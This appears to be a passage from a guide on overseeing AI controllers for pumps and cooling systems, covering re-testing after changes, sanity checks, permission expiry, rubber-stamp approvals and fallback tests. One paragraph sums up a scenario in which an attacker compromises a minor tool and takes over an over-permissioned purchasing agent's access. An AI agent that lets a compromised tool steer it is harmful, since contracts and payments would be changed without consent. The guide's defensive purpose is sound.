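| Model | Error rates and hours of safe operation | Tests of the interlock and float switches | All offline tests, then shadow operation |
| Prompt, for a language-model agent | The same as for a model | The same as for a model | The same, with reworded instructions |
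| Sensor | Detection delays and the baseline for drift | Tests of equipment that doesn't use the sensor | Sensor faults, then shadow operation |
| Plant | The simulator's accuracy, the envelope and the time to harm | Checks of the controller's permissions | Replay on an updated simulator, then deliberate tests |
| Supplier | Promises about updates, warnings and support | The company's own tests, if the software is identical | A check of the software version and a night-time call to the new contact |

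Many of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were sensitive to rewording, so a change of prompt may matter more than people used to ordinary software expect. A supplier can also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so the contract should require the supplier to give notice of a replacement.

Such changes accumulated quickly in the cooling trials. At one site Luo and colleagues studied, recalibrating the temperature sensors made the readings jump. Engineers also changed the software that passed commands to the equipment several times during the experiment. The AI retrained every day, so the savings of 9 and 13 percent came from a series of models trained by the same method rather than from a single model.

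The researchers could not fully re-test every day, so they wrote down a few dozen relationships that any sound model should reproduce. For instance, they changed a chiller's temperature setting by half a degree and compared the predicted change in energy use with what experts and past data suggested. The combined score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. A pump controller could be checked in a similar way, such as by testing whether it predicts that the water level will fall when a pump speeds up. Such checks catch gross errors with little effort, but a controller that can flood a street still needs storm tests.

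Yokogawa's operating record may combine two versions of its model. The company announced in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after modifications at the plant. It later reported that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown. Both statements could be true if the old model still worked and the engineers improved it anyway. In that case, the 35-day run used one version and the year of operation mostly used another, so a buyer should ask how many hours each version ran.

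### How the process fails

The most common failure is probably a pilot that never ends. In a scenario from ASD's ACSC, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access and reviews its permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool then gains the agent's access, and can change contracts and approve payments. Operators can find permissions that should have ended by keeping a register with an expiry date for every grant of authority and comparing it with the permissions active in the control system. Better still, they can set the controller's account to expire automatically on a dry weekday when staff are at the station, so that the pumps return to float-switch control if the review is forgotten.

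Operators can also start approving requests without reading them. A 99.5 percent approval rate may be a sign of this, or the system may be excellent. If the approval log shows operators taking three seconds to decide on requests that take twenty to read, that suggests they aren't reading them fully. For firmer evidence, the company can plant requests that a careful operator would refuse, and block them before they reach the equipment. If operators approve 12 of 20 planted requests, the company can no longer rely on their approval as a check.

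Operators tend to loosen thresholds once a budget depends on the savings. Suppose the finance plan counts on a full year's saving, and a month later somebody raises the inflow limit from 120 to 150 litres a second, which cuts the time to harm at the edge of the envelope from 500 seconds to 400. Reviewers can find this sequence by comparing the change history for the limits with the budget. Some changes are justified, however. At the cooling sites, engineers were right to change limits so tight that the AI had no permitted action left or that even the conventional controller broke them. The record should therefore include the reason for each change and the tests that came before it.

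A failed fallback can go unnoticed until the company needs it. The maintenance log should give the date of each float-switch test, the water level at the start, and whether the switches brought the level down. Tests passed in dry weather are weak evidence that the switches will work in a storm. The staff roster may also show that the last person who ran the station by hand has retired. When the latest realistic test is older than the safety case assumes, the company should withdraw the controller's autonomy until staff have repeated the test.
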